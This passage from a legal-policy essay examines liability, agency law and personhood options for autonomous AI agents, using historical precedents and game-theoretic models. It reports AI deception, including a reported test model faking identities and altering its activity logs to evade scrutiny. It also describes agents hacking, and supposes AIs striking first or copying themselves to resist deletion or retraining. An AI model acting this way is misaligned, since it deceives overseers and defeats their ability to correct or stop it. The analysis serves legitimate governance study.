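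Ayres and Balkin's rule is sometimes stricter for AI than for people. In the United States, a politician who sues a writer for defamation must show that the writer knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. This requirement exists because fear of lawsuits would otherwise stop people from speaking. A program feels no such fear and has no liberty to protect, so Ayres and Balkin would hold a chatbot's designers liable for crimes it invents about a politician if they were merely careless in designing or training it. To the objection that readers have an interest in what chatbots say, they reply that the law doesn't excuse a malicious writer just because readers wanted the story. That reply is weaker for honest mistakes, which the requirement for human writers was meant to protect. Developers might respond to the risk of liability by making chatbots refuse to discuss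 a politician's real criminal convictions.

A court applying a standard of reasonable care has to examine how people designed, tested and supervised the system. In OpenAI's case, a plaintiff could point to the alert in June and the advice that there was no need to stop the activity. But if the owner took every reasonable precaution and the agent escaped anyway, negligence law leaves the loss with the victim. This will matter more for moderate-power systems than for the programs of 2024 that Ayres and Balkin had in mind. Strict liability, which they accept wherever the law already imposes it on people, would compensate these victims, but it would make careful owners pay too.

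### What agency law asks of an agent

A human buyer who signed the oak contract would probably have broken several duties to the furniture maker. Agency law requires human agents to stay within their authority, interpret their instructions as the principal would reasonably want, report what the principal would want to know, and put the principal's interests first. Sometimes they must also check with the principal before acting, and a five-year commitment would have been a good reason to do so.

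Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses these duties to identify what can go wrong with AI agents. One problem is that an owner may not know beforehand what a general-purpose agent can do, or afterwards whether it did the job properly. Another is the discretion an agent has when its instructions are incomplete. In Kolt's example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months, but doesn't say which platform to use, which customers to approach or which sales methods are acceptable.

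Loyalty is a less obvious problem because an AI agent has no bank account of its own, and Kolt found only limited, though growing, evidence that agents pursue their own interests. But an agent can still serve someone other than its user. For-profit companies build the leading agents, and an agent might pass the furniture maker's confidential prices to its developer to train another model. Kolt raises the possibility of presuming an agent disloyal until it can justify its conduct.

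These duties are hard to transfer to AI. A human agent must disclose material facts that the agent knows, but what an AI system "knows", and whether it reports this accurately, are open scientific questions. The standard American definition of agency also requires the agent's consent, which an AI agent has no legal capacity to give. A legislature could require AI agents to be loyal without bringing anyone closer to knowing how to build them. Kolt writes that translating the duty of loyalty for AI is, on some level, the alignment problem itself.

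Kolt argues that agency law's usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work either, because AI agents make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. Kolt wants new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible, assign liability for them, and take account of people other than their users. Developers and users would do the practical work, such as building an agent that asks before committing the firm for five years and keeping records of what it did.

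### Whose act the contract was

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, have more confidence in existing law. They call AI agents phantoms because the agents' actions affect people's rights although the law doesn't recognise the agents themselves. In their view, debates about AI personhood confuse three separate matters:

- Status concerns whether a system is a legal person with rights.
- Attribution concerns what intention the law ascribes to the system's conduct, and who is responsible for it.
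- Governance concerns how liability rules, regulation and insurance reduce risk and compensate victims.

Courts can attribute intent to an AI system, and decide who is responsible for what it does, without making it a legal person. They already ascribe intentions to companies, which have no minds, and make employers pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work.

Gervais and Nay argue that treating an AI agent's conduct as intentional does not in effect make the agent a legal person, as a critic could object. They say intent is attributed separately under each legal doctrine, so the same conduct might count as intentional in a civil suit but not in a criminal trial. Responsibility also ultimately rests with a human or a company, and the agent gains no right to own property, sue or make contracts for itself.

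The first issue with the oak contract is authority. Agreement in contract law is judged by outward signs, and American law already accepts contracts that software makes without human review. The firm required a manager's approval above $5,000, so the agent probably had no actual authority to sign. It may still have had apparent authority, which exists when a principal's own behaviour leads an outsider to reasonably believe that an agent can make the deal. If the firm had introduced the agent as its buyer and paid for every previous order, the merchant would have a strong claim over another routine order. But a five-year contract at two and a half times the firm's usual spending isn't routine, and a merchant who knew the firm should perhaps have telephoned to check. The outcome depends much more on what the merchant had seen than on how the agent works.

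The agent's behaviour matters more if it lied. Suppose it told the merchant that the firm was opening a second workshop, and the merchant leased a warehouse to serve it. A claim for deceit would normally require an intention to mislead. Gervais and Nay offer five factors for deciding whether to treat AI conduct as intentional:

| Factor | How it applies to the invented workshop |
|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | Nobody told the agent to make up a workshop, so the lie was more than a mechanical result of its instructions |
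| Goal persistence | If the logs show that it lied only after two honest requests for a discount had failed, the lie looks purposeful |
| Inducement of reliance | The firm gave the agent a human name and the title of purchasing manager |
| Opacity | If the firm cannot reconstruct why the agent lied, a court could draw conclusions against it |
| Deployment context | This counts for little, because a timber merchant is not a child or a patient |

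The first four factors favour the merchant, so the firm would be responsible for the lie much as if an employee had told it. But the autonomy factor also creates a difficulty, because the further an agent strays from its instructions, the more intentional its conduct looks and the harder it is to argue that the firm authorised it. Gervais and Nay answer that a principal who grants broad discretion accepts the risk of how the agent will use it. That argument fits the instruction to buy at the lowest cost better than it fits the $5,000 limit.

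The proposed factors are not yet part of any recognised legal test, according to a commentary by the law firm Jones Walker on Mondaq. Courts can decide simple cases without them. Jones Walker cites a Canadian tribunal that rejected Air Canada's argument that its website chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements.

Gervais and Nay also ran two experiments to see whether agents behave in ways that courts treat as signs of intention. In the first, they asked an agent to build a small web server and introduced faults such as missing software and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, the agent often changed its methods and sometimes gave up, but never switched to another goal. In the second, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. The agents invented budget ceilings and cost constraints without being told to, and reached agreement every time.

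Gervais and Nay take the constant agreement as a sign that the agents were reliable. The furniture maker might disagree, since an agent that always reaches a deal may be unable to walk away from a ruinous one. The experiments are also fairly weak evidence about agents in general, because Claude Code, an AI programming agent, designed, ran and first evaluated them with minimal human direction. They matter more because they make it harder for owners to claim ignorance. A firm that knows agents bluff, and deploys one in a sensitive market without safeguards, will find it harder to call the result an accident. Gervais and Nay think such a firm might even be criminally reckless, though they want criminal law kept as a backstop.

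### Agents that refuse illegal orders

Holding owners liable afterwards does little to stop an owner who orders an agent to break the law and expects to get away with it. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that developers build agents that refuse such orders. They expect agents to become as competent as human experts at computer-based work, and therefore able to commit many of the crimes that people commit with computers. In high-stakes settings such as government, they want agents to follow a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law, and to be loyal to their principals only within those laws. Their proposal relies on models' ability to read laws as written, whereas earlier proposals relied on translating statutes into computer code.

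Suppose the owner of the furniture firm tells the AI purchasing agent to fix prices with a rival workshop. An ordinary email program would send the owner's proposal to the rival. A human buyer might refuse, partly for fear of prison. A law-following AI agent would also refuse, even though it cannot be imprisoned and belongs to the person giving the order.

The firm could still sell or delete a law-following agent. It could not use the agent to fix prices, but it never had a legal right to do that, since Honoré's list of the incidents of ownership includes a duty not to use a thing harmfully. The law normally enforces that duty by punishing the owner, whereas a law-following agent would prevent the owner from committing the offence with it.

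The law would also have to limit the owner's right to modify the agent. The furniture maker has its model's weights and could retrain the model to obey any order. Developers can prevent such retraining by keeping weights private, but those that release open-weight models would have to rely on a law against it, which would be hard to enforce in private workshops.

The agent itself would have the duty, but fining it would achieve nothing, so any sanction would have to fall on whoever built or deployed it. Regulators would also have to find out whether an agent obeys the law when nobody is testing it. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes a report by Britain's AI Security Institute on Anthropic's Mythos 5. During cybersecurity testing, the model created fake identities, tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code and,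 when challenged, altered its earlier activity to look harmless. An agent that can do this might also pass a test of whether it obeys the law without reliably obeying it.

A law-following agent would sometimes misjudge the law and deny its owner a lawful service. The owner would also need a way to tell a justified refusal from a fault. An agent that refuses an order should still let its owner switch it off, because otherwise a safeguard against unlawful orders would leave the owner unable to control the agent.

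Law-following would have helped most in a case like the attack on Hugging Face, where nobody ordered the break-in and an agent that respected computer crime law would have refused to take part. It would not have prevented the oak contract, which was foolish but legal. The furniture maker needed either an agent with the loyalty that Kolt describes or a bank that would refuse to make the payment.

### Categories between tool and person

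Two papers from 2026 propose finer categories so the law does not have to treat every AI system as either a tool or a person. In *Beyond Tools and Persons*, Ning and Ding (2026) score systems as minimal, moderate or deep on four dimensions: computing, physical action, social ties with people, and independent thinking. They use these scores to place each system in one of three tiers.

"Confined Actors", such as factory robots and recommendation algorithms, would come under stricter product liability. Makers and deployers of "Socially-Aware Interactors", such as companion robots and AI tutors, would owe duties of care to the people who depend on these systems. The top tier, for future systems that score high on all four dimensions, would receive a limited form of legal personhood, so it falls outside the category of duties without rights.

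The middle tier already restricts owners. Ning and Ding would protect a companion robot from arbitrary deactivation, because an elderly person attached to it could suffer if the manufacturer switched it off for business reasons. They present this as protection for the person, not as recognition that the robot has moral status. But somebody would have to decide what counts as arbitrary, and an owner who suspected a dangerous fault could not safely wait for that decision.

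Their tiers are also a poor measure of control. The furniture maker's agent might score highly on computing and thinking, but it has no body and few social ties, so it would be a Confined Actor. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would probably be in the same tier, below a companion robot that stays in one room. Ning and Ding acknowledge that their framework mainly fits systems that deal with people in recognisable social ways, and that systems like trading algorithms may need different measures.

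They also admit that nobody has validated the combined scores and that manufacturers would have an incentive to make products look less social than they are. They propose independent audits, a role for affected people in disputes, and reassessment after major updates or long use. Reassessment after long use is sensible because a cleaning robot can become someone's main companion without any technical change.

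Fourie classifies agency instead of products. Agency can be moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. A company's legal agency is collective and non-human, and nobody disputes it. An AI agent's legal agency would be individual and non-human, a combination Fourie calls controversial.

If legal agency is separate from moral agency, a court can decide whether the purchasing agent's email changed anyone's legal position without first deciding whether the system has moral agency. Fourie would consider recognising AI legal agency when a system's persistent, hard-to-detect behaviour cannot be traced adequately to a human decision. Developers, owners and deployers would keep their existing responsibility. But Fourie defines legal agency as an ability of legal persons, so recognising it would probably mean giving the system some legal status.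 The typology doesn't specify which rights and duties would follow or how anyone would enforce them.

### Defendants who are missing or cannot pay

Most of these duties depend on an identifiable person or company that can pay, except where developers have successfully trained the agent to obey the law.

| Proposal | Who owes the duty | Who bears the sanction | What others must be able to observe |
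|---|---|---|---|
| Ayres and Balkin | Designers, deployers, hosts and users | The same people and companies | How they designed, tested and used the system |
| Kolt | In practice, the people who build and use the agent | The people behind the agent | What the agent did and whose interests it served |
| Gervais and Nay | The agent's human or corporate principals | The principals, perhaps through insurance | The agent's instructions, logs and behaviour |
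| O'Keefe and colleagues | The agent, through its design | In practice, whoever builds or deploys it | Whether it refuses illegal orders outside tests |
| Ning and Ding | Makers and deployers, and top-tier systems themselves | Makers and deployers, with sanctions on top-tier systems unspecified | The system's abilities and its ties with people |

Suppose a court enforces the oak contract and the furniture maker's assets are worth $200,000. The merchant might resell the oak to reduce its loss, but it could recover at most $200,000 from the firm. Gervais and Nay propose requiring insurance, creating pooled compensation funds or holding whole enterprises liable. Insurance could also provide some control over agents before a loss occurs if insurers refused to cover an agent that can sign contracts of any size. But insurers would need good records of past losses to set prices, and according to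 California, OpenAI has not made most of its incidents public. Someone who downloads a model and runs it anonymously may not buy insurance.

Identifying the human behind an AI agent is the harder problem. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who argues that non-human legal persons have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace, whereas an AI agent can act without legal status and sometimes without any identifiable human in charge. She concludes that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that the real issue is enforcement. Her argument challenges both advocates of personhood and Gervais and Nay, who write that AI conduct is traceable to an identifiable human principal, "and must be". Requiring this is reasonable, but the operator of the agent that attacked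 Scott Shambaugh remained anonymous.

The duties Ayres and Balkin would place on designers and hosts are a partial answer. A cloud company could be liable for an untraceable program on its servers if a reasonable host would have known that the program might cause harm, even though Fagan would not make the company the program's owner. The tax-filing program's customers might then have somebody to sue. Hosts would have to look more closely at what their customers run, which would somewhat reduce privacy, and a host abroad might ignore a judgment against it.

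Kolt quotes the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who compares forgotten agents to space junk, satellites that people launched and then lost track of. Kolt's remedy is visibility, which, like registration, has to be in place before an agent is deployed. O'Keefe and colleagues' approach would still help if an owner disappeared, because the agent could remain disposed to obey the law, but it would not help with an agent whose developer never trained it to do so.

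Some gaps may close through ordinary litigation. In August 2026, Fourie wrote that nobody had attributed the unauthorised actions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents to the companies or to individual developers. By November, California had sued OpenAI. Litigation works against a rich company that has a known address and can still shut its system down, so it does not work for high-power systems. A court also could not make the agent itself pay as long as the law denies it property.

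## Historical precedents: animals, slaves, ships, corporations and rivers

Property that acts without its owner's direction existed long before AI. Legal systems had to decide who would pay when a bull broke a fence or a Roman slave made a bad bargain. They later developed other arrangements for ships, companies and rivers. Writers on AI have borrowed from all of these precedents, although each addressed a particular problem that AI shares only in part.

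### Keepers of dangerous animals

A tiger can escape even if its owner takes every precaution. Under England's Animals Act 1971, the keeper of an animal from a dangerous species is strictly liable for the harm it does. The keeper of a dog, horse or other ordinary animal is strictly liable only if, roughly, the animal had a known trait that made the harm likely or severe.

The rule spares victims from having to prove what the keeper did wrong. It also gives people a reason to build a stronger cage or keep a less dangerous animal. Under the Act, someone who loses or abandons an animal remains its keeper until somebody else becomes one. This provision deals with a situation like that of Tyler Cowen's investor, who renounces ownership of a profitable AI agent to avoid tax.

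If the law treated AI agents like tigers, the furniture maker would be liable for any harm its purchasing agent caused, however thoroughly the company had tested the agent. But tigers are all dangerous in much the same way, and that doesn't change from year to year. The purchasing agent became more dangerous when it received a company card, and the next software update could change the risk again. Lawmakers would have to classify deployments instead of species, and keep revising the list. Unlike tigers, AI agents can also cause harm far away, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into the computers of distant organisations.

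### The Roman slave's fund

Roman slaves ran shops, banks and estates, although the law regarded them as things. SCL's *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* explains that nobody could enforce an agreement against a slave, so making one would have been very unwise without some special rule. One solution was the *peculium*, money or property that a master let a slave manage. In *Contracts*, a chapter of his book on robots and the law, Pagallo (2013) likens the *peculium* to an early limited company. The fund still belonged to the master, but the slave's trading partners could claim against it, and the master usually owed them no more than it contained.

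The cap had exceptions. A master who had ordered a deal, or had appointed someone to run a business or a ship, could be liable beyond the fund, according to the jurist Gaius, cited in Digital Bytes' newsletter article *Rome’s 2000-year-old answer to AI liability*. Such a master could post a notice warning customers off. The Digest of Justinian, which Pagallo quotes, required the notice to be in plain letters readable from the ground, in Greek or Latin depending on the place. If rain destroyed the notice, the master was liable. He was also liable if the manager took it down to deceive a customer, unless the customer had joined in the fraud. Roman lawyers had therefore considered an agent that tampers with its own restrictions, and they held whoever appointed it liable.

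Pagallo proposes a "digital peculium" for robots that trade. The owner would give the robot a fund and would be liable only up to the value of that fund, plus any compulsory insurance. Suppose the furniture maker had given its agent $30,000 and published the fact. A timber merchant considering the $1.5 million oak contract would have seen that the fund covered little more than one month's deliveries, and would probably have asked for the manager's signature. If the merchant had gone ahead without it, the firm would have lost $30,000 and survived. Under the rules Gaius describes, the firm might have been liable for more, since it had appointed the agent as its buyer.

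A fund mainly protects people who can check it before they deal with the agent. Hugging Face never agreed to deal with OpenAI's agents, so a notice would not have helped.

When a slave stole or damaged something, Roman law let the master either pay the victim or surrender the slave, so the master never had to lose more than the slave was worth. If the master sold the slave first, the choice passed to the buyer. This remedy works poorly for AI because models can be copied. The furniture maker could surrender its agent and keep an identical one, and the merchant could have downloaded the underlying model for free. OpenAI would lose much more by surrendering a secret model, so it would presumably pay the damages instead.

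A more serious limit of the comparison is that slaves were human beings, and the law that made them useful in trade also wronged them. Pagallo borrows the accounting arrangement, which can make sense for a machine even though it was part of an indefensible institution.

### A ship as defendant

A ship can wreck a pier and sail away, and its owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Maritime law therefore lets the claimant sue the ship itself, as *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes. If the owners do not appear in court and satisfy the claim, the court can sell the vessel or its cargo and pay the claimant from the proceeds. Owners often provide security to get a seized ship released, because it earns nothing while idle.

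Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, suggest that courts could likewise seize an AI agent's operating capital or "arrest" its software. Seizing the capital looks more promising, because an agent that rents its computers would stop once it could not pay for them. Arrested ships can be sold, but few people would buy software that had just caused a disaster. Arrest also depends on a ship's need for ports and on a crew that obeys the officer who comes aboard. An agent that could move its money or code before they were seized would be much harder to hold.

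### Companies without people

The corporation lets many people invest in a venture that can outlive them, without risking more than they put in. A corporation is a legal person, but humans make its decisions.

The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2016 that American law might let a limited liability company continue with no people in it. Someone sets up the company as its only member, the legal term for an owner, signs an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever an AI system decides, and then withdraws. Matthew Scherer, another legal scholar, examined the statutes and concluded that this would not work. Bayern also described a way round the problem. The founder creates two companies with the same kind of agreement, makes each a member of the other, and withdraws from both, which leaves each company with the other as its only member.

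The tax-filing program could belong to such a company. The program would then have a registered name and an identified legal person as its owner, as Blycha and colleagues' registry would require. Customers could sue the company, but there would be no human being to question or who stood to lose anything. Bayern's argument is about what the statutes permit, and a judge faced with two shell companies that owned each other might reject it.

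Lynn LoPucki, a critic of Bayern, warned that such companies would help people evade responsibility and called for laws to prevent them. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, finds that no jurisdiction has passed a law specifically against them, although rules that make companies disclose their human owners partly address the danger. The American rules have covered far fewer companies since March 2025, when the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

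### A river with guardians

In 2017, after more than a century of Māori claims, New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person under the name Te Awa Tupua. The local Māori regard the river as an ancestor to whom they owe care, a relationship that ordinary property law could not express. Two guardians now act for the river, one nominated by the Crown and one by the tribes with interests in it. Leibo and colleagues point out that this differs greatly from ownership, because a guardian has duties towards a ward rather than rights over a thing.

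Guardians are useful because a river cannot represent itself in court. Ecuador solved the same problem by letting anyone sue on nature's behalf, and in 2011 private citizens won a case to stop a road expansion that was damaging a watershed.

The river's status protects it from people, whereas most proposals for AI status are meant at least partly to protect people from AI. Unlike a river, an AI system could also have plans and mislead its guardians by flattering them or keeping information from them. The guardians would then have as little real authority as Aghion and Tirole's uninformed boss.

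Anyone asked to be the guardian of an AI agent capable of hacking would also want to know whether they could be held liable for harm it caused. When an Indian court declared the Ganges a legal person in 2017, the state government appealed, partly because it was unclear whether flood victims could sue the officials named as guardians. The Supreme Court suspended the ruling.

### Personhood as a bundle

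Leibo and colleagues conclude from these cases that no single legal status will suit every AI system. They regard personhood as a bundle of obligations, some owed by the entity (its responsibilities) and some owed to it (its rights). Societies can separate these obligations and assign whichever ones solve a given problem. A ship, for example, has mostly responsibilities, while a river has mostly rights. The idea of dividing the bundle comes from Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom, who showed that communities divide property rights, for instance by letting someone use a piece of land but not sell it. Leibo and colleagues are pragmatists, so they see no need to discover whether an AI system is "really" a person before deciding whether it can be sued.

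One proposed example is a "Chartered Autonomous Entity", which could own property, make contracts and exist indefinitely. In return, it would have to keep to its mandate, be transparent, avoid systemic harm and maintain itself. A "flexible" entity would have no fixed mandate, and a "temporary" one would have to delete itself under specified conditions.

These bundles would considerably restrict owners. If the furniture maker's agent had a right to exist indefinitely, the firm could no longer delete it at will. The temporary version is safer in this respect, provided somebody can enforce the agent's duty to delete itself when it fails to do so.

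A bundle of responsibilities also needs what Leibo and colleagues call an address, a stable way to identify the entity and make it bear the consequences of its actions. A person's body or a company's registered office serves this purpose. An AI agent might evade a sanction by copying itself and getting new credentials, much as dishonest directors abandon an indebted company and start again under another name.

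Leibo and colleagues outline two remedies. An agent could have a permanent identity tied to money that it would forfeit for bad behaviour. Alternatively, it could operate only within a network of supervisors, peers and organisations, some of which would share the penalty if it did harm. Either way, the companies that supply the underlying models would refuse to serve agents without valid credentials. That might work well for agents that depend on a hosted model, but the furniture maker runs a downloaded model and needs no supplier's permission.

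### An agent that outlives its owner

Leibo and colleagues are most concerned with an agent that earns enough to pay for its own server and keeps running for years after its owner dies. They note that people might come to trust such an agent to settle disputes, so it need not be a criminal or a nuisance.

Suppose a retired programmer builds an agent that decides refund disputes between online sellers and their customers for a small fee. She dies, and her nephew inherits everything she owned without knowing the agent exists. Five years later, a marketplace changes the format of its records. The agent misreads them and wrongly awards customers $400,000 of the sellers' money, with only $60,000 in its own account.

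Property passes to successors when its owner dies, so the nephew probably owns this agent. He has legal control of it but no practical control, because he doesn't know there is an agent to switch off. Leibo and colleagues would call the agent ownerless, but their description would better fit one whose owner hid behind anonymous companies.

| Precedent | Who or what would owe the sellers | What they could collect |
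|---|---|---|
| Dangerous animal | The nephew, if inheriting the agent made him its keeper | Up to $400,000, if he has it |
| Slave's fund | The nephew, up to the value of the fund | $60,000 |
| Surrender of the slave | The nephew, who could hand over the agent instead of paying | An agent they no longer trust |
| Ship | The agent's own assets | $60,000, plus whatever the software would sell for |
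| Company | The company, if the programmer had formed one | $60,000, unless a court made someone else pay |
| River | The agent, through its guardians | $60,000, though attentive guardians might have caught the error |

Only the keeper's liability could produce much more than $60,000, and a man who had never heard of the agent would have to pay it. Giving the agent legal status would let the sellers claim its account without first finding out who owned it. This is a modest advantage, and a court could already order the server company to disconnect the agent without that status.

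Leibo and colleagues consider the simpler rule that every AI system must have an identifiable person or company as its owner or guardian. They think it would fail because the owner or guardian can disappear, and because an owner can argue that it neither controlled nor foresaw what the system did. A keeper's strict liability would defeat that argument. The disappearance of owners and guardians is a harder problem, and the best reason to give a few systems some status of their own.

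### Whether a system with its own goals can be owned

Karsten Brensing, an independent researcher who runs the AGI Rights Project, argues that ownership applies only to objects, which people can control, transfer and use without the objects' consent. He thinks a system is no longer an object in this sense once it pursues goals that nobody can fully predict or control, can change its own objectives, reasons strategically about its place among institutions, and responds to norms. He calls continuing to claim ownership of such a system the "legal objectification of an actor" and compares it to slavery.

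The law doesn't require owners to have full control of what they own. People can own tigers, though nobody can fully predict or control one, and the law responds to the danger by holding owners liable for harm more readily. Likewise, a furniture maker can use its legal rights to stop a rival from stealing its private data, whether or not its AI agent obeys it.

The argument relies heavily on the comparison with slavery, because slaves, unlike tigers, responded to norms and thought about institutions. But slavery was wrong because slaves had lives and interests of their own, not because they were hard to control or good at planning. Owning a person who obeyed every order would have been just as wrong. The comparison therefore needs a similar premise about AI, which Brensing's proposal deliberately does without. He separates moral status, which concerns what people owe to an entity, from legal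 agency, which concerns how to organise responsibility, and says that he addresses only legal agency.

Brensing also argues from uncertainty. He thinks treating a conscious being as a thing would be a much worse mistake than protecting a thing unnecessarily, so institutions should prepare for the possibility. This is a reasonable case for caution about how people treat AI systems, but it doesn't show that an owner's title lapses when control weakens.

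His own design also retains most of an owner's powers. An AI system would run the daily business of an operating company, probably in Cyprus or Malta. A human-controlled holding company would own the operating company and could veto its decisions or shut it down. Half the profits would go to research, legal work and political advocacy, including for the possible recognition of artificial entities. A pilot is under development. People could learn something from the arrangement about AI-run companies, but in law it is closer to the Roman fund than to emancipation.

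The moral objection to owning AI therefore has to be argued separately from the question of control. If a system could suffer, or had interests that mattered, owning it might be wrong even if it did exactly what its owner wanted. A computer virus, by contrast, may be completely beyond its author's control, but calling it property does not wrong it. Bryson's answer is that people should build only machines to which they owe nothing, but nobody has a reliable test for identifying those machines.

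A society that took the objection seriously could restrict what owners do, as animal cruelty laws do, or go further and abolish ownership of such systems. Either way, it would still have to decide who may stop a dangerous one. Courts can restrain dangerous people even though those people have full legal rights, so a system's moral status would not settle who may control it.

### Shielding the people behind the machine

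Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017) accept that a legislature could make a machine a legal person, but they object that people would use such machines to escape liability, and that no one could hold the machines to account if they violated other people's rights. They were responding to the European Parliament's suggestion of an electronic personality for robots. Pizzetti notes in *Robots and the Transformations of Legal Personhood* that the EU has not pursued this idea and now treats AI systems as products.

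They illustrate the danger with the International Tin Council, which a group of states set up by treaty and which bought tin to support its price. The price collapsed in 1985, and the Council could not pay its debts. Its creditors sued the member states and lost, because the Council was a separate legal person and the House of Lords found no rule that made the states responsible for its debts. Courts can disregard a company's separate status and make its owners pay, which lawyers call piercing the veil, but they rarely do. One of Bayern's companies would have no owners for a court to make pay.

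Pagallo (2018), in *Vital, Sophia, and Co*, replies that Bryson and her co-authors confuse personhood with accountability. Roman slaves were not legal persons, yet they were accountable to some degree in business. The law could therefore register AI agents, insure them or give them funds without making them legal persons. Pagallo rules out legal personhood for AI agents for the foreseeable future.

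He is right that accountability doesn't require personhood, but owners could still use an agent's fund to shield themselves from liability. The cap on liability is what protects an owner, and a fund can have one as easily as a company can. Suppose a dishonest trader puts $1,000 in an agent's fund, has it sell $1 million of defective goods, and withdraws the proceeds. If the cap holds, the buyers can recover at most $1,000 between them. Pagallo's earlier chapter even lists users' ability to avoid responsibility for malfunctions as an advantage of holding robots liable.

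Brensing answers the objection by leaving ultimate liability with the holding company. But that company also has limited liability, so claimants can recover only up to the value of its assets, unless a court pierces the corporate veil and holds its shareholders liable.

### Capital, insurance and guardians

The most direct safeguard is to require enough capital and forbid the owner to withdraw it. This would stop the trader with the $1,000 fund, but it ties up money that a business could use elsewhere. The furniture maker would have to set aside $1.5 million, more than seven times its assets, to cover the oak contract in full. It would be cheaper to bar the agent from making commitments larger than its fund, as a Roman master could with a notice, because $30,000 would then be enough. That limit works only for contracts, since the damage from a break-in has no agreed maximum. If the capital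 requirement were large enough to cover that damage, only the richest companies could afford advanced agents.

Insurance spreads the risk, and Britain already requires it of people licensed to keep dangerous wild animals. It can be expensive when a technology has a poor safety record. By 2005, according to Pagallo, the US Air Force's Predator drone had 32 times as many accidents per flight hour as manned aircraft. Premiums for scientific drone flights came to nearly 85% of the hourly operating cost. Premiums that high would keep some useful AI agents out of service, but they would also give developers a strong reason to make them safer.

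Guardians can act before the harm occurs. If the programmer had named one for her refund agent, the guardian would have known it was still running and might have noticed the changed records. But paying a skilled guardian could use up the agent's $60,000 within a year. Guardians may stop paying attention if they are not liable for mistakes, but few people will take the job if they are liable for everything.

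Lawmakers could also make the fund the first source of compensation and leave the owner liable for the rest. This would be the simplest way to deal with the shield, as long as the owner is known and can pay. But it would remove much of the *peculium*'s appeal, since a single bad contract could again ruin the furniture maker. A legislature could reasonably cap the owner's liability at the value of the fund for contracts, where the other side can check the fund and refuse to deal, but not for harm to strangers.

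All these safeguards are plausible for low-power systems, whose money and computers a court can reach. With moderate-power systems, they work only if the agent can't empty its account or deceive its guardian. A high-power system could ignore them. A fund might also give a moderate-power system something to lose. Some Roman slaves saved their *peculium* to buy their freedom, which gave them a strong reason to look after it. These precedents don't show whether an AI system would care about its money in the same way.

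## Game-theoretic models of giving AI systems contract and property rights

Salib and Goldstein argue that current law gives a capable AI system no reason to stay on good terms with its owner, because the system can own nothing and the owner may delete it at any time. A Roman slave who was saving to buy his freedom did have such a reason. Salib and Goldstein would give capable AI systems the private law rights that companies already have, namely to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. Their aim is to keep people safe, so their argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious or can suffer.

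They have in mind moderate-power systems whose goals conflict with people's and which can anticipate what people will do.

### Why each side gains by striking first

Suppose a company owns an AI system that shares 40% of its goals, and could replace it with one that shares 80%. The company has a strong reason to switch, and the law lets it delete or retrain the old system. A system that foresees this has a reason to act first, perhaps by copying itself elsewhere or disabling the people who could stop it. The company can foresee that too, which gives it another reason to switch quickly. It may move faster than is good for everyone else, because it keeps the whole profit from the switch while the rest of humanity shares the risk of retaliation.

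Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between humans and AIs in which each side can attack or ignore the other. Deleting, retraining or completely controlling an AI counts as an attack. Each side wants its attack to be final, because a loser that recovered would strike back. The matrix below lists the AI's payoff first in each cell.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
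| AI ignores | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

If humans ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by ignoring them. Attacking is therefore better for the AI whatever humans do, and humans face the same payoffs. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both ignored the other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual attack is its only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither player could do better by changing only its own choice.

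The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. The order reflects assumptions that the winner takes what the loser would have used, that fighting destroys some of it, and that an attacker does better than a victim. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game, and they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. That makes it a good test of a remedy, but it doesn't show that conflict is likely. For instance, a system that didn't mind deletion would have no reason to strike first. The incidents of 2026 don't show whether conflict is likely, because none tested whether an agent would fight to keep running.

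### Threats and a right to survive

Criminal law controls dangerous people mainly by threatening to punish them. Salib and Goldstein think such threats wouldn't work on an AI that already expects its owner to delete it, much as a person facing execution has little to lose by committing another crime. O'Keefe and colleagues propose training AI agents to follow the law, which would make threats unnecessary, but only if the training worked.

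A legislature could instead give AI systems a right not to be deleted or given new goals, while still letting owners make them work all day. In the article's version of this game, the AI gets 1,500 by obeying and only 1,000 by fighting. Humans get 3,500 by exploiting the AI and 3,000 by leaving it alone, so both sides avoid conflict.

That peace is fragile because it requires more than 4,000 to share. The two sides are dividing the 5,000 that humans could have gained by attacking a peaceful AI. The AI must receive more than 1,000 or it will fight. Humans must keep more than 3,000 or they will stop exploiting the AI, and the AI would then do best by attacking them. If a one-sided attack yielded 3,999, the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no division would keep the peace.

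The right also lacks credibility. The AI's owner loses whatever the right gives the AI, so the AI has reason to expect that people will repeal it. If AI systems were growing stronger, people might also attack them while they still could. Salib and Goldstein call this a Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian who attributed the Peloponnesian War to Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power.

### Adding trade

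Trade can make both sides richer, which gives both a reason to let it continue. But an ordinary sale can be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay 3 for goods worth 6 to her. If both sides keep the agreement, each ends up with 3. Without contract law, someone who cheats gets 5 and the victim gets nothing, so neither risks a deal and each stays at 1. If a court will make the cheater pay damages, cheating yields only 2, so both do better by keeping the agreement.

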